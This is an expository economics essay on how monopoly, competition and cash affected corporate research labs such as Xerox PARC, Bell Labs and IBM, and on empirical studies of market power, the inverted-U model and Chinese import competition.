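Xerox let some of its technologies go deliberately. It licensed Ethernet to Metcalfe for $1,000 because it wanted a common standard that would connect its printers to other companies' computers. Chesbrough's full survey, *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, finds that Xerox went from leaving the spin-offs alone to running its own venture fund, and finally kept only those that fitted its strategy. Xerox owned more than 30 percent of Documentum when the company went public, a stake worth about $100 million.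 Letting go of the companies it considered marginal meant losing its share of whatever they might later have earned.

### The 1975 settlement

Xerox protected its copiers with more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to other makers of plain-paper copiers. It sued IBM for infringement when IBM brought out a copier in 1970, and Litton when Litton did the same in 1972. Late that year the FTC accused Xerox of monopolizing the market. In *Industry structure investigations*, Goetz and Schwartz (2011) focus on the charge that the patents were so extensive, complex and obscure that they eliminated effective competition.

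Leasing may also have kept competitors out. Van Dyk Research, which entered the market in 1973, claimed in its own lawsuit against Xerox that newcomers needed vast amounts of capital because customers had become so used to renting (*Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp.*, D.N.J. 1979). For example, a company leasing out 10,000 machines that cost $2,000 each would have to spend $20 million before it collected much rent.

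Xerox settled in 1975 under a consent decree that required it to license all its copier patents, including future ones issued up to 1981. Each competitor got its first three licences free and paid royalties of at most 1.5 percent of its revenue for the rest. Xerox also had to drop its infringement suits and offer machines for sale as well as on lease. The decree covered foreign patents too. Hansard (1976) records that a British inquiry found the licensing policy of Rank Xerox, the company's British affiliate, against the public interest, but recommended nothing further because the American order already dealt with it.

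More than a dozen companies entered the American copier market during the 1970s, including Kodak, Canon and Ricoh. Between 1972 and 1977 prices fell by more than 30 percent, and Xerox's share of net new placements fell from nearly 100 percent to less than 20 percent. The decree can't explain all of this, because IBM and Litton had entered before it. Xerox still had many older machines out on lease, so its income fell much more slowly than its share of new business.

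Mamrak tested whether the licensing led to more invention by comparing 2,210 narrow technology classes before and after 1975. Patenting by companies other than Xerox rose more in classes where Xerox held a larger share of the patents. The estimated effect is about 160 extra patent applications a year, or 1.4 percent, but the standard error implies a range from almost none to about 320. Japanese companies with experience in related technology accounted for most of the increase, concentrating on small desktop machines that Xerox had neglected. A growing market for small copiers could have produced some of the same pattern without the decree.

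When AT&T had to license its patents in 1956, follow-on invention by other companies increased only outside telecommunications. According to *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary by Mamrak's employer, Charles River Associates, the result differed from Xerox's because patents were the main barrier to competitors in copiers, while other barriers remained in telecommunications after Bell's patents were free.

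### Why missed products put a laboratory at risk

PARC continued to do well for some time after the decree. Mamrak estimates that Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer patent applications a year after 1975 than a comparable group of companies. Even this may overstate the fall in research, because Xerox had less reason to patent inventions that it would have to license. PARC kept its generous budgets while Xerox was losing its dominance in new copier sales, which suggests that spare cash mattered more than a secure market position. But PARC was supposed to get Xerox into other businesses, so trouble in copiers may have made it look more necessary.

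PARC later lost some of its independence. Taylor resigned in 1983 after disputes with management, and many of his colleagues followed him to Digital Equipment Corporation. Xerox turned PARC into a subsidiary with outside clients in 2002 and donated it to SRI International, the former Stanford Research Institute, in 2023. It would be hard to blame the 1975 decree for these changes because so much else happened to Xerox in those years.

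Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest a more direct threat to a laboratory. A company that repeatedly fails to profit from its research may cut or abandon it. By Nelson's reasoning, a company that has seen others profit from its inventions may expect to keep less of the benefit from the next one. It could then reject a project it would once have funded, even if it has as much cash as before.

The company should also count its successes. One product like the laser printer can pay for many failed projects, and Xerox's return on PARC doesn't depend on how rich Adobe became. But a research director defending a budget will be asked about Adobe. At IBM the argument became urgent in the early 1990s, when the company began losing money and its new chief executive, Lou Gerstner, considered dividing the research division among the business units.

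## What happened to corporate laboratories when competition arrived, 1984 to 2010

Gerstner kept IBM's research division in one piece, although IBM lost money every year from 1991 to 1993, including about $8 billion in 1993. But IBM's research output shifted from papers toward patents. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, reports that IBM staff published 594 scientific papers in 1981, a peak of 1,212 in 1992, and only 602 in 2006. Between 1992 and 2006, IBM's patents rose from 853 to 3,626 a year, so the number of papers for every ten patents fell from about fourteen to fewer than two.

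Some of this change began before the losses. IBM rewarded its scientists through a points system, and in 1989 it began requiring them to earn between a quarter and a half of their points through patents. It also pushed its research units toward commercial work. Scientists may therefore have spent less time on papers and more on patent applications, without IBM spending any less on research. The number of papers also kept falling for twelve years after IBM returned to profit in 1994. If IBM's science had depended mainly on spare cash, some of it should have come back with the profits. IBM's ability to capture the benefits of research explains the record better, because it could license a patent or use it against a competitor, while anybody could use a published paper.

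### Bell Labs after the breakup

AT&T's laboratory faced competition several years before IBM's losses. The breakup of AT&T took effect on January 1, 1984, and ended the license contract through which telephone subscribers had paid for research. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance network and most of Bell Labs. The local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies, the Baby Bells, which set up a joint laboratory called Bellcore.

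AT&T's research and development budget grew faster than inflation after the breakup, from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to about $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a 1989 magazine report quoted in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). About 10 percent of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research.

Michael Noll, a communications professor cited by the National Research Council, counted 1,200 researchers at Bell Labs and its offshoots in 1981, about 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. His figures for all research and development spending at these companies rise from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. He had probably adjusted the 1981 figure for inflation, because it is twice the Bell Labs budget that Physics Today gave for that year. If he hadn't, spending grew little in real terms, because prices roughly doubled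 over those twenty years.

AT&T continued to fund Bell Labs with a percentage of its telecommunications revenue, so it could afford to keep its researchers. But its long-distance customers could now switch to MCI or Sprint, which had no comparable laboratory to fund. Riordan writes that it became harder and harder to justify research that might not help profits within several years.

The kind of research changed before the amount fell. AT&T reorganized itself into business units in 1989, and in the early 1990s Bell Labs put more people into software, speech recognition and networking, and fewer into robotics and superconductivity. According to a late-1990s profile in MIT Technology Review, physical scientists made up about half of the research staff of 1,300, down from about 80 percent. About half the researchers had also worked on joint projects with business units, which set milestones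 and deadlines. Scores of veterans left, and so many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara that their former colleagues called it Bell Labs West.

In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took the Bell Labs name and most of the staff. About a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T and formed AT&T Labs. Lucent did very well at first, and some very long-range research survived there. One laboratory of about 140 people did most of the long-range physics, and nearly half of its work had a horizon of more than 20 years. The astrophysicist Tony Tyson mapped dark matter, and the neurobiologist Alan Gelperin studied how slugs remember smells.

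Lucent also expected these scientists to help with practical problems. Gelperin worked on a sensor that let a checkout machine tell broccoli from lettuce. Tyson thought this pressure was healthy and that conditions for discovery might be better than at any time since the 1950s. Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate who had worked at Bell Labs, understood why the company had changed the laboratory but called the result a great loss for the country.

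The telecoms boom ended around 2001, when telephone companies that had borrowed heavily to build networks stopped buying equipment and Lucent's sales collapsed. Lucent funded Bell Labs at roughly 1 percent of its revenue, according to the National Research Council, so the research budget shrank with the company. Current and former managers estimated that the budget fell from $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million by 2003. AT&T Labs also shrank, laying off close to half of its researchers in 2002, according to a newspaper report summarized by the Slashdot reader Frisky070802 in *AT&T Labs' Brain Drain*. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company withdrew from basic physics.

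The crash makes these last years a poor test of how competition affects research. Lucent's rule of spending 1 percent of sales on research worked much like the old license fee, except that the fee had applied to the revenue of a growing monopoly. Under that rule, a company that loses two thirds of its sales will cut research by two thirds, whether or not it has new competitors. These later cuts are evidence for the spare-cash channel.

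The move away from physics is harder to explain by a shortage of cash, because the total number of researchers was growing at the time. It fits a loss of security, since AT&T could no longer count on having the same customers in twenty years, and a loss of benefits, since the Baby Bells could now buy their equipment from somebody else. The regulatory channel fits the evidence least well, because the fee that regulators had approved ended in 1984 and the number of researchers was higher thirteen years later.

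### Bellcore and shared research

The Baby Bells' local subscribers still had no other provider, so the companies could probably have kept paying for research. They had agreed to fund Bellcore for an initial period of roughly five to seven years. But as they began to compete with each other, they became less willing to share a laboratory, and in the mid-1990s they put Bellcore up for sale, as The Scientist's *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* reports. Under its new owner, Bellcore had to look for other customers and radically changed its research program.

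This supports the explanation that companies fund research when they can capture its benefits. When each company served its own region, a better switch helped all seven and hurt none. Once they were competitors, each company was paying a seventh of the cost of research that also helped six rivals. The decree reduced the benefits further by barring the Baby Bells from making equipment, so they could use an invention in their networks but not manufacture it for sale.

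Noll (1991), in *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, argued that it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay for most of the industry's research. He also considered the products Bell Labs developed expensive and uncompetitive. He proposed a national research institute, funded by a tax on the gross revenue of every telephone company. Research Money's *Boosting long-term telecom research subject of new debate as industry crisis lingers* reports that in 2003 he was still arguing for a national laboratory, with about 1,200 researchers and a budget of $300 million a year. A tax on all companies would have restored the most useful feature of the license fee, since no company could undercut the others by refusing to pay for research.

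### Inventions by other companies

Telecommunications could still have gained from the breakup if other companies' additional inventions outweighed those lost at Bell Labs. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer sorted American patents into narrow technical fields. They counted a field as affected by the breakup if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, before the government sued. They compared 232 affected fields with 6,144 related ones in which Bell had been less active, with 1981, the year before AT&T agreed to the breakup, as the baseline.

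Patenting in the two groups followed nearly the same path from 1970 to 1982, then grew faster in the affected fields. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in those fields than the comparison implied (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent). The increase was about 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors.

Bell's own patenting declined. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successors with a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that matched Bell's record up to 1981. AT&T, Bellcore and the Baby Bells together filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a drop of 24 percent from Bell's earlier level. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the decline, because IBM makes up almost half of the average and began to reward its scientists for patents in 1989.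 In a similar comparison, Bell's successors filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the most-cited tenth for their field and year. Watzinger and Schnitzer take this as a sign that Arrow's replacement effect had been holding Bell back.

Patenting probably increased elsewhere because other equipment makers finally had customers, which free access to Bell's patents in 1956 had not given them. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Most of the extra patents came from firms that had patented before, so experienced inventors were ready to enter the market.

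More patents can mean only that companies are keener to patent. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore looked at research and development spending by 78 companies with no connection to Bell. In telecommunications, this spending rose from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983, and total spending per company also grew faster than in related industries. The estimated increase in patenting falls only to 16 percent when software and data patents, whose legal and regulatory position had changed around 1980, are left out. The study also found a 15 percent increase in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

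This is good evidence that the breakup increased invention, but it doesn't settle what happened to long-horizon research. The data end in 1990, before most of the changes at Bell Labs, and a laboratory can stop doing basic physics for years before its patenting falls much. Scientists later won four Nobel Prizes for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. Evidence from Europe suggests that patents and basic research can move in opposite directions. *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2005) describes a study by Mario Calderini and Paola Garrone of 17 telephone monopolies whose markets governments had opened to competition. These companies published fewer papers and filed more patents as competition approached and arrived.

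### Electric utilities

Electric utilities are a better test than Bell Labs because there were many of them and they did not all face competition at the same time. Like AT&T, American utilities had been able to recover research spending from customers who had no other supplier. During the 1990s, some states began to restructure their electricity markets, allowing new companies to generate power and some customers to choose their supplier.

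In *Powering Progress*, Sanyal and Cohen (2009) tracked American utilities' spending on research and development from 1990 to 2000 and found that it fell by 78.6 percent in total after restructuring.

Utilities cut research substantially early in restructuring, and even when they only expected it. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when their state passed its restructuring law. The early cuts are the most informative, because utilities that only expected competition still had their customers and approved rates.

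Expecting competition could be enough to make a utility cut long-term research, because a distant project pays off only if the utility still has its customers by then. For example, a hypothetical project that would save $10 million in ten years is worth about $5.6 million today, at a 5 percent discount rate, if the utility has a 1 percent chance each year of losing those customers. If that chance rises to 10 percent, the project's value falls to about $2.1 million, even though the utility's current profit has not changed.

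The early cuts therefore suggest that research depended more on a secure market position than on spare cash. Spending fell again when the law changed, which is some evidence that regulation mattered too. Utilities may also have cut early because they expected to lose the ability to pass research costs on to their customers.

Restructuring also broke up some large utilities, and larger utilities do more research. Jamasb and Pollitt think this could account for a large part of the decline, but the estimates they collected don't all support this. If research rises faster than size, with an elasticity of 1.4, splitting a utility into equal halves cuts total research by 24 percent. With an elasticity of 0.84, from more recent data, the split raises it by 12 percent. Even the highest estimate, 1.8 for shared and outsourced research, gives a fall of only 43 percent, so smaller companies alone can't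 explain a drop of nearly 80 percent.

Utilities' shared research went through a change similar to Bellcore's. In another study that Jamasb and Pollitt describe, Linda Cohen and Paroma Sanyal separated the research utilities did themselves from the research they paid others to do or did jointly. They scored deregulation from 0 to 3. At average spending levels, each step up the scale was associated with $1.08 million less spending on internal research and $1.55 million more on external research. Once competition arrived, external research declined and internal research partly recovered. This recovery is hard to reconcile with Sanyal and Cohen's later finding that competition itself reduced research. The overall decline is therefore better established than the effect of competition after it arrived.

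Some of the spending may have been wasteful. Jamasb and Pollitt (2008), in *Liberalisation and R&D in network industries*, report that utilities and their equipment suppliers appear to have become more productive in research even as spending declined. In *Electricity Sector Liberalisation and Innovation*, they report that British electricity patents outside nuclear power increased after the market opened. But utilities cut research faster than their other spending, so the cuts were not just part of a general economy drive. French researchers studying the American and British reforms also found a shift from long-term projects to work with immediate uses. *Why and how to subsidise energy R+D* describes how innovation in British electricity, which the government at first had no policies to support, collapsed and later recovered.

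Competition may not be the only reason utilities cut research. Governments also tended to cut their energy research budgets around the time of the reforms, so utilities may have been responding partly to a general loss of interest in new energy technology. Utilities had also never spent much on research compared with other industries, which may have made it easier to cut.

### Fewer papers from large companies

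The decline in IBM's papers was part of a wider change. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific papers to 4,608 listed American companies that did research and development and held at least one patent. Among the companies that published, the average number of papers fell by about 60 percent between 1980 and 2006, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

Much of the fall came from newer companies that published little. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. They published about a third fewer papers in the most influential journals. Across all the publishing companies, publication in the least influential journals barely changed.

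Companies probably did not just continue the research and keep the results secret. If they had, they should have held back applied work first, because it is more useful to competitors, and the influential journals probably contained more of the basic work. Arora and colleagues also cite government figures showing that research, both basic and applied, fell from 28 percent of corporate research and development in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009.

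To find out why companies did less research, the study examined the value of the research they already had. An existing research group gains value if new research becomes more expensive, much as old houses do when building costs rise, but loses value if research becomes less useful to its owner. Among companies with established research, an additional paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s and about $295,000 a decade later, while the value of patents did not fall.

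Acquisition prices seemed to follow the same pattern as stock prices. In the earlier years of a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, buyers paid more for companies that had published more scientific papers, but this premium had disappeared by the later years. These are associations, and publishing may reflect other traits of a company, but both results suggest that companies were getting less benefit from their own research. Their patents cited scientific papers at least as often as before, so science itself had not become less useful.

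One explanation is that companies no longer had to do the science themselves. By the 1980s American universities were much stronger than they had been when General Electric and AT&T built their laboratories, and a 1980 law encouraged them to patent and license their discoveries. In a later survey, 49 percent of innovating companies said their most important new product had come from outside the company. This explanation fits the evidence well, since a company can keep using science while producing less of it.

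Companies had also become narrower. Nelson's argument implies that a company has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery after it sells its side businesses. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to narrower companies and globalization. The published version discusses both as possible causes but does not test them. Competition could also contribute by making each leaked result more damaging, but studies of Chinese imports disagree about whether competition raises or lowers patenting.

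Many critics blame impatient shareholders. Investors did trade more often, with annual turnover of shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange rising from 12 percent in 1960 to 73 percent in 1987. The stock market results can't rule this explanation out, because impatient investors would also undervalue research that would eventually be profitable. But patents take years to become profitable too, and investors valued them as much as before, so the explanation works only if investors were impatient mainly about science.

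American companies as a group were more profitable in 2006 than in 1980, so a general shortage of cash can hardly have caused the decline. The decline best fits the explanation that companies were capturing less of the benefit of their research. Universities offered a cheaper source of science, and narrower companies were less able to use their own. Drug companies, whose new products are unusually well protected by patents, published more papers overall, although even they published less in the most influential journals. Energy companies show the same pattern, but patent protection is a less obvious explanation there.

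## Measuring whether market power and size raise research spending

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few famous laboratories and from industries where the rules changed suddenly. Economists have also compared hundreds or thousands of ordinary companies to test the Schumpeterian hypothesis, the claim that large firms and firms with market power do more research and innovation than small, competitive ones. Large firms spend more on research, but roughly in proportion to their size. The findings on market power conflict. Nearly all of them concern patents or total research and development (R&D), most of which is development rather than research.

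### Size and concentration

In the 1960s the American economist F. M. Scherer found that bigger companies took out more patents, as did companies in more concentrated industries, where a few sellers make a larger share of the sales. Among the largest companies, though, extra size brought fewer and fewer extra patents. *Empirical studies of innovation and market structure* (Cohen and Levin, 1989) reviewed the many similar studies that followed. Among companies that did any R&D, spending rose roughly in proportion to size. So a company with $10 billion in sales would do about as much R&D as ten companies with $1 billion each, though the ten might spend less of that total on long-horizon research.

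The link between concentration and research spending weakened once researchers allowed for differences between industries. An electronics company has more new science to work with than a cement company, however many competitors each has. If electronics is also more concentrated, a simple comparison can make concentration look like the cause of the extra research. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, summarize the 1989 review as finding that technological opportunity and appropriability clearly encouraged innovation, while the role of market structure remained "deeply ambiguous".

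Concentration can also result from innovation, since a company with a better product takes customers from its competitors. Exadaktylos, Ghodsi and Rungi (2023), in *What do Firms Gain from Patenting?*, followed 179,660 information and communication technology companies in 39 countries from 2009 to 2017. In the first year after a patent grant, smaller companies' market share rose by about 31 percent relative to its earlier level, while larger companies had no measurable gain. Profits did not rise in either group, so a growing market share does not necessarily give a company spare money.

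Research costs can limit the number of companies too. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on a product, and sellers have $200 million left after paying for production. If each company must spend $20 million a year on research to compete, the market can support ten companies. If each must spend $50 million, it can support only four. Each of the four is larger and does more research than any of the ten, but the need for expensive research caused the concentration, rather than the reverse. After paying for research, none of the companies has any economic profit.

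Later studies followed the same companies over time, which let them control for permanent differences between companies. In the 1990s Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen used a record of more than 4,000 important British innovations, compiled from surveys of experts. Industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports later innovated more. But within an industry, companies with larger market shares innovated more, and their stock market value rose more with each innovation. The three economists thought this fitted Gilbert and Newbery's argument that a dominant firm has more to lose if another firm gets an invention first. So a leading company may do more research than its competitors even though the industry as a whole would do more if the leader faced more competition.

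### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) tries to explain why competition might both encourage and discourage innovation. Its model combines Arrow's point about existing profits with Schumpeter's about the reward for success. In the model, each industry has two companies, which are either technologically level or one step apart.

Some made-up figures illustrate the two forces. When competition is weak, two level companies earn $40 million each, and one that moved ahead would earn $60 million, so innovation is worth $20 million to it. When competition is strong, price cutting leaves the level companies with $5 million each, but one that moved ahead would still earn $50 million. Innovation is then worth $45 million, because it lets the company escape the price cutting.

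A company that has fallen behind faces the opposite incentive. Suppose it earns nothing now and would catch up with the leader if it innovated. Catching up is worth $40 million when competition is weak but only $5 million when competition is strong, so stronger competition removes most of the reward for innovating.

The overall effect depends on how many industries are level. When competition is weak, laggards have good reason to catch up and level companies have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries are level. More competition then raises innovation, mainly by making level companies try harder. When competition is already strong, level companies soon pull apart and laggards rarely catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a discouraged laggard, so further competition reduces innovation. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

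The model leaves out research by dominant firms. Whenever the leader innovates, the follower automatically copies the leader's old technology, so the leader can't get more than one step ahead. The leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none. This makes the model a poor guide to why dominant firms ran laboratories such as Bell Labs and IBM's research division, even if it predicts patenting in ordinary industries quite well.

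For their data, Aghion and colleagues used 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted each company's American patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited more often, and averaged the counts by industry and year. To measure competition, they first calculated

margin = (operating profit − cost of capital) / sales

with capital costing 8.5 percent a year. The competition score is 1 minus the average margin in the industry, so a score of 1 means that companies earn nothing beyond their costs.

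After allowing for permanent differences between industries and for changes common to all of them, the fitted curve is

log of expected patents = constant + 387.46c − 204.55c²

where c is the competition score. It peaks at c = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which is an average margin of 5.3 percent. The same equation implies about 36 percent fewer patents at a margin of 10 percent than at the peak, and about 31 percent fewer at a margin of 1 percent. The typical industry was already close to the peak.

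Innovation could also have changed the margins, so the study re-estimated the curve using events that altered competition for other reasons and found little change. These events included privatizations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority on industries such as brewing and razor blades.

This well-known result is limited evidence about monopoly because most of the industries had average margins between zero and roughly 13 percent. The left-hand side of the curve therefore describes moderately profitable industries, and a near-monopolist like Xerox in 1972 is well outside this range. The margin also deducts the cost of capital, which makes it close to economic profit per dollar of sales. A high margin could therefore affect research because competition is weak or because the company has money to spare, and the curve doesn't show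 which.

The evidence on research spending is also thinner than the evidence on patents. When Aghion and colleagues replaced patents with R&D, the curve kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant, partly because British companies did not have to report R&D before 1990. Griffith, who co-wrote that study, and Van Reenen list R&D among the alternative measures that gave the same result, which somewhat overstates the R&D finding.

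### Different shapes in other data

*Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) repeats the exercise with listed American manufacturers. Hashmi used exchange-rate changes as an outside source of variation in competition, since a stronger dollar makes imports cheaper. More competition was associated with slightly fewer patents, and the inverted U did not appear. He suggested that British companies were closer to each other technologically than American ones, so more of them had a reason to innovate to get ahead of close rivals, but he acknowledged that the two samples might simply differ.

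Correa and Ornaghi (2014) found the opposite in another American study, *Competition & Innovation*. They used more than two decades of data on manufacturing industries and found faster progress, in both patents and productivity, where competition was stronger. Correa also found that competition and innovation rose together before 1982 but had no clear relationship afterwards. The United States set up a specialized appeals court for patents in 1982, which may have changed what companies chose to patent. A change in patent law can apparently alter the result even if companies do the same amount of research.

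Swiss, Dutch, French and South African data have supported the inverted U, while Swedish and Japanese data have not. The relationship was positive in Spain. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", though they add that the average relationship is more positive than negative. Their reading of the direction of the evidence seems fair, but the disagreement about the United States makes it hard to say where the peak is, or whether every country has one.

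Studies of single industries avoid some of these problems because economists can model how the companies compete. In hard disk drives, existing manufacturers innovated less than newcomers because they did not want to replace their own products, as Arrow's argument predicts. A study of later years, when mergers reduced the industry to three global companies, estimated that innovation rises with each company added to a market, up to three, but that the gain from adding more is unclear.

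The result was different for computer processors. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4 percent more without its smaller competitor AMD. A processor lasts for years, so a monopolist runs out of customers unless it gives them a reason to upgrade. Customers were still better off with AMD in the market, because prices were lower. Customers notice this kind of innovation within a few years, so the estimate doesn't support the claim that a monopolist can afford to wait decades for research to pay off.

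### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

China's exports grew very fast in the 1990s and 2000s, and faster in some industries than in others. This let economists study increases in competition whose causes had little to do with research in the importing countries. Two well-known studies did so and found opposite effects.

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied companies in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. Patents and R&D spending rose in industries where China's share of imports rose. Later patents cited the new patents at least as often as they had cited earlier ones, which is some evidence that companies weren't just patenting minor improvements for fear of Chinese copying. Companies with few patents or low productivity shrank or closed, which shifted jobs toward more advanced companies.

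To check the direction of causation, the study used textile and clothing quotas that ended after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas covered 77 percent of cotton fabric products but only 2 percent of wool fabric products, and all women's dresses but only 5 percent of men's trousers. Rich countries had begun imposing such quotas in the 1950s, so the pattern probably reflected old political bargains more than prospects for new technology. When the quotas ended, imports of the affected products from China rose by an average of 240 percent.

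Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, examined more than 170,000 American patents that 6,081 listed companies had applied for in five years between 1975 and 2007. They compared changes in patenting with the growth in Chinese imports from 1991 to 2007, and used the earlier patents to check for trends that predated the imports. Because American demand could also have raised imports, they predicted imports from China's exports to eight other rich countries. Companies in the affected industries lost sales and stock market value, cut R&D and took out fewer patents. Patents by universities and government bodies in the same technical fields did not decline, which suggests that companies' patenting did not fall simply because there were fewer new ideas in those fields.

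| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Bloom and colleagues | Autor and colleagues |
| Companies | Listed and private; median of 100 employees among those that patented | Listed |
| Measure of competition | China's share of an industry's imports | Growth in Chinese imports relative to the size of the American market |
| Patents, for a 10-point rise | About 3 percent more | About 13 percent fewer |
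| R&D, for a 10-point rise | About 12 percent more | About 10 percent less |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies measured competition differently. If imports supply a fifth of a market, a ten-point rise in China's share of imports raises its share of the whole market by only two points. A two-point rise in the American measure would be associated with about 2.7 percent fewer patents. The two effects are then similar in size but opposite in sign.

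The American estimate is more robust than the European one. Patenting in computers was already growing quickly before Chinese imports arrived, while patenting in chemicals was flat. Far more of the imports then came in computers, which hid their negative effect on patenting. Autor and colleagues found almost no effect until they made a separate allowance for just those two sectors. They then found a clear decline, which remained when they compared each narrow industry only with itself. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in each narrow industry in Europe, their estimate for patents shrank by more than 40 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

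Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, also found several coding errors in an important check on the European patent result. After they corrected the errors, the effect was not statistically significant. This leaves less of a contradiction to explain, though it doesn't show that Chinese competition reduced European patenting.

Both research teams have suggested that the inverted U could explain the difference. European markets in the 1990s were more regulated and more divided by national borders, so competition there may have had more room to increase before it discouraged companies. American markets may already have been past the peak. The United States also had larger gaps between leading and lagging companies, and the model predicts that laggards will be the ones to give up. Within the United States, patenting did fall more at weaker companies, but the difference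 was statistically clear only when the study divided companies by capital per worker.

The inverted U can explain either result after the fact, so this is a weak test of it. The studies also differ in simpler ways. Many of the European companies were small and private, and Europe's trade with China was more balanced, so companies there may have lost fewer sales. Like the American study, a later European one based its predictions on other countries' imports, and it still found a positive effect, so method alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

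Van Reenen and Bloom have also proposed that imports can free engineers for research. A company may keep its engineers on an old product because moving them would mean giving up the profits it earns. When cheap imports destroy those profits, the company has less to lose by moving the engineers to something new. In this account a fall in profit encourages innovation, the reverse of what the spare-cash explanation predicts. The company must still be able to pay the engineers while they develop the new product.

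The American figures suggest a more mechanical response. For each point of import competition, companies' worldwide sales fell by about 0.8 percent and their R&D by about 1 percent. On average, they spent nearly the same share of revenue on R&D as before, much as AT&T and Lucent had set aside a fixed percentage of revenue for Bell Labs. A company that follows such a rule will cut research when its revenue falls, even if its managers value research as much as before.

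### Separating market power from cash

A company can have market power without having spare cash. Suppose it has sales of $100 million, production costs of $90 million, and spends $5 million on research, software and advertising. Its profit is $5 million. If its production costs then fall to $80 million and its other costs rise to $15 million, its prices are much further above the cost of production, but its profit is still $5 million.

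*The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (Hasenzagl and Pérez, 2023) estimates that the average markup in the American economy, the gap between price and the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 10 to 23 percent between 1970 and 2020, while profits stayed at 18 percent of national output. It attributes this to fixed costs such as R&D, advertising and regulatory compliance, which absorbed the extra income. These estimates are sensitive to method, and an earlier study put the markup at 61 percent in 2016. If the profit share did stay flat, companies as a group gained market power without gaining money they could spend freely. Some of the higher markup may have paid for research, which would then be a cost of staying in business rather than a use of surplus profit.

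*Financing Innovation and Growth*, a 2009 article by James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen, examines how listed American high-technology companies pay for R&D. These companies rely mainly on cash flow, the money their operations bring in, and on selling new shares. Bank loans suit research badly because most of the money goes on salaries, and a bank can't repossess a scientist's knowledge if the project fails.

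Young companies spent more on R&D when they had more cash flow or had raised more from shareholders. Mature companies showed no such link. The effect on young companies was large enough to explain most of the boom in American R&D during the 1990s, when investors were eager to buy technology shares.

R&D and cash flow could rise together even if a company could borrow freely, because research may look more promising in years when sales are good. The difference between young and mature companies makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since promising research should have attracted money at both. Young companies had smaller reserves and shorter records to show investors.

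This is evidence that research depends on cash, but it is little evidence that the cash must come from a monopoly. The companies whose research was most sensitive to money were often too young to have much market power, and they could get the money from investors. The result for mature companies is easy to overread, because yearly changes in cash flow can't show what a company would do if its margins fell for good. A rich company can use its reserves to keep its scientists through a bad year, but the reserves would run out if its margins never recovered.

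Cartels offer a more direct test, because companies that fix prices can earn more without becoming more inventive or driving anyone out. Hyo Kang examined every cartel case that the American authorities prosecuted and found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the authorities broke them up. Griffith and Van Reenen report that he attributes the difference to easier financing rather than to weaker competition as such. This is some of the better evidence that spare cash increases innovation. But a cartel also protects its members from sudden price wars, so they could have been responding partly to greater security.

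A lack of money could explain the American import study's results too. The companies that cut patenting most tended to be less profitable and more heavily in debt. Autor and colleagues describe them as weak competitors, which fits the discouraged followers in the inverted-U model, but they also had the least money to sustain research through a bad period.

### What patents and R&D budgets leave out

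Almost every estimate here depends on patents, total R&D or productivity, and none of these measures long-horizon research well. Total R&D is mostly spending on development, while patents count the results a company thinks are worth protecting. A patent may cover the basic technology of a new industry or a better razor handle. Weighting patents by citations helps account for differences in importance but doesn't show how long the work took or whether anyone had a product in mind. Productivity also rises when a company copies a method that others already use.

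If a company moves $10 million from basic physics to product engineering, its R&D total doesn't change and its patents will probably increase, so these studies would record either no effect or more innovation. IBM made a similar shift from papers toward patents after 1992. In the European import study, the largest increase in patents came just three years after the increase in competition. Some long-horizon work could have been close to completion by then, but most of the response must have come from projects that could be finished quickly.

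R&D totals are too coarse to reveal the loss of a small research programme. In the study by Autor and colleagues, the average increase in Chinese competition between 1999 and 2007 implies a fall in R&D of about 6 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. If long-horizon research made up 5 percent of R&D, a company could cut all of it and its total R&D would fall by no more than this margin of error.

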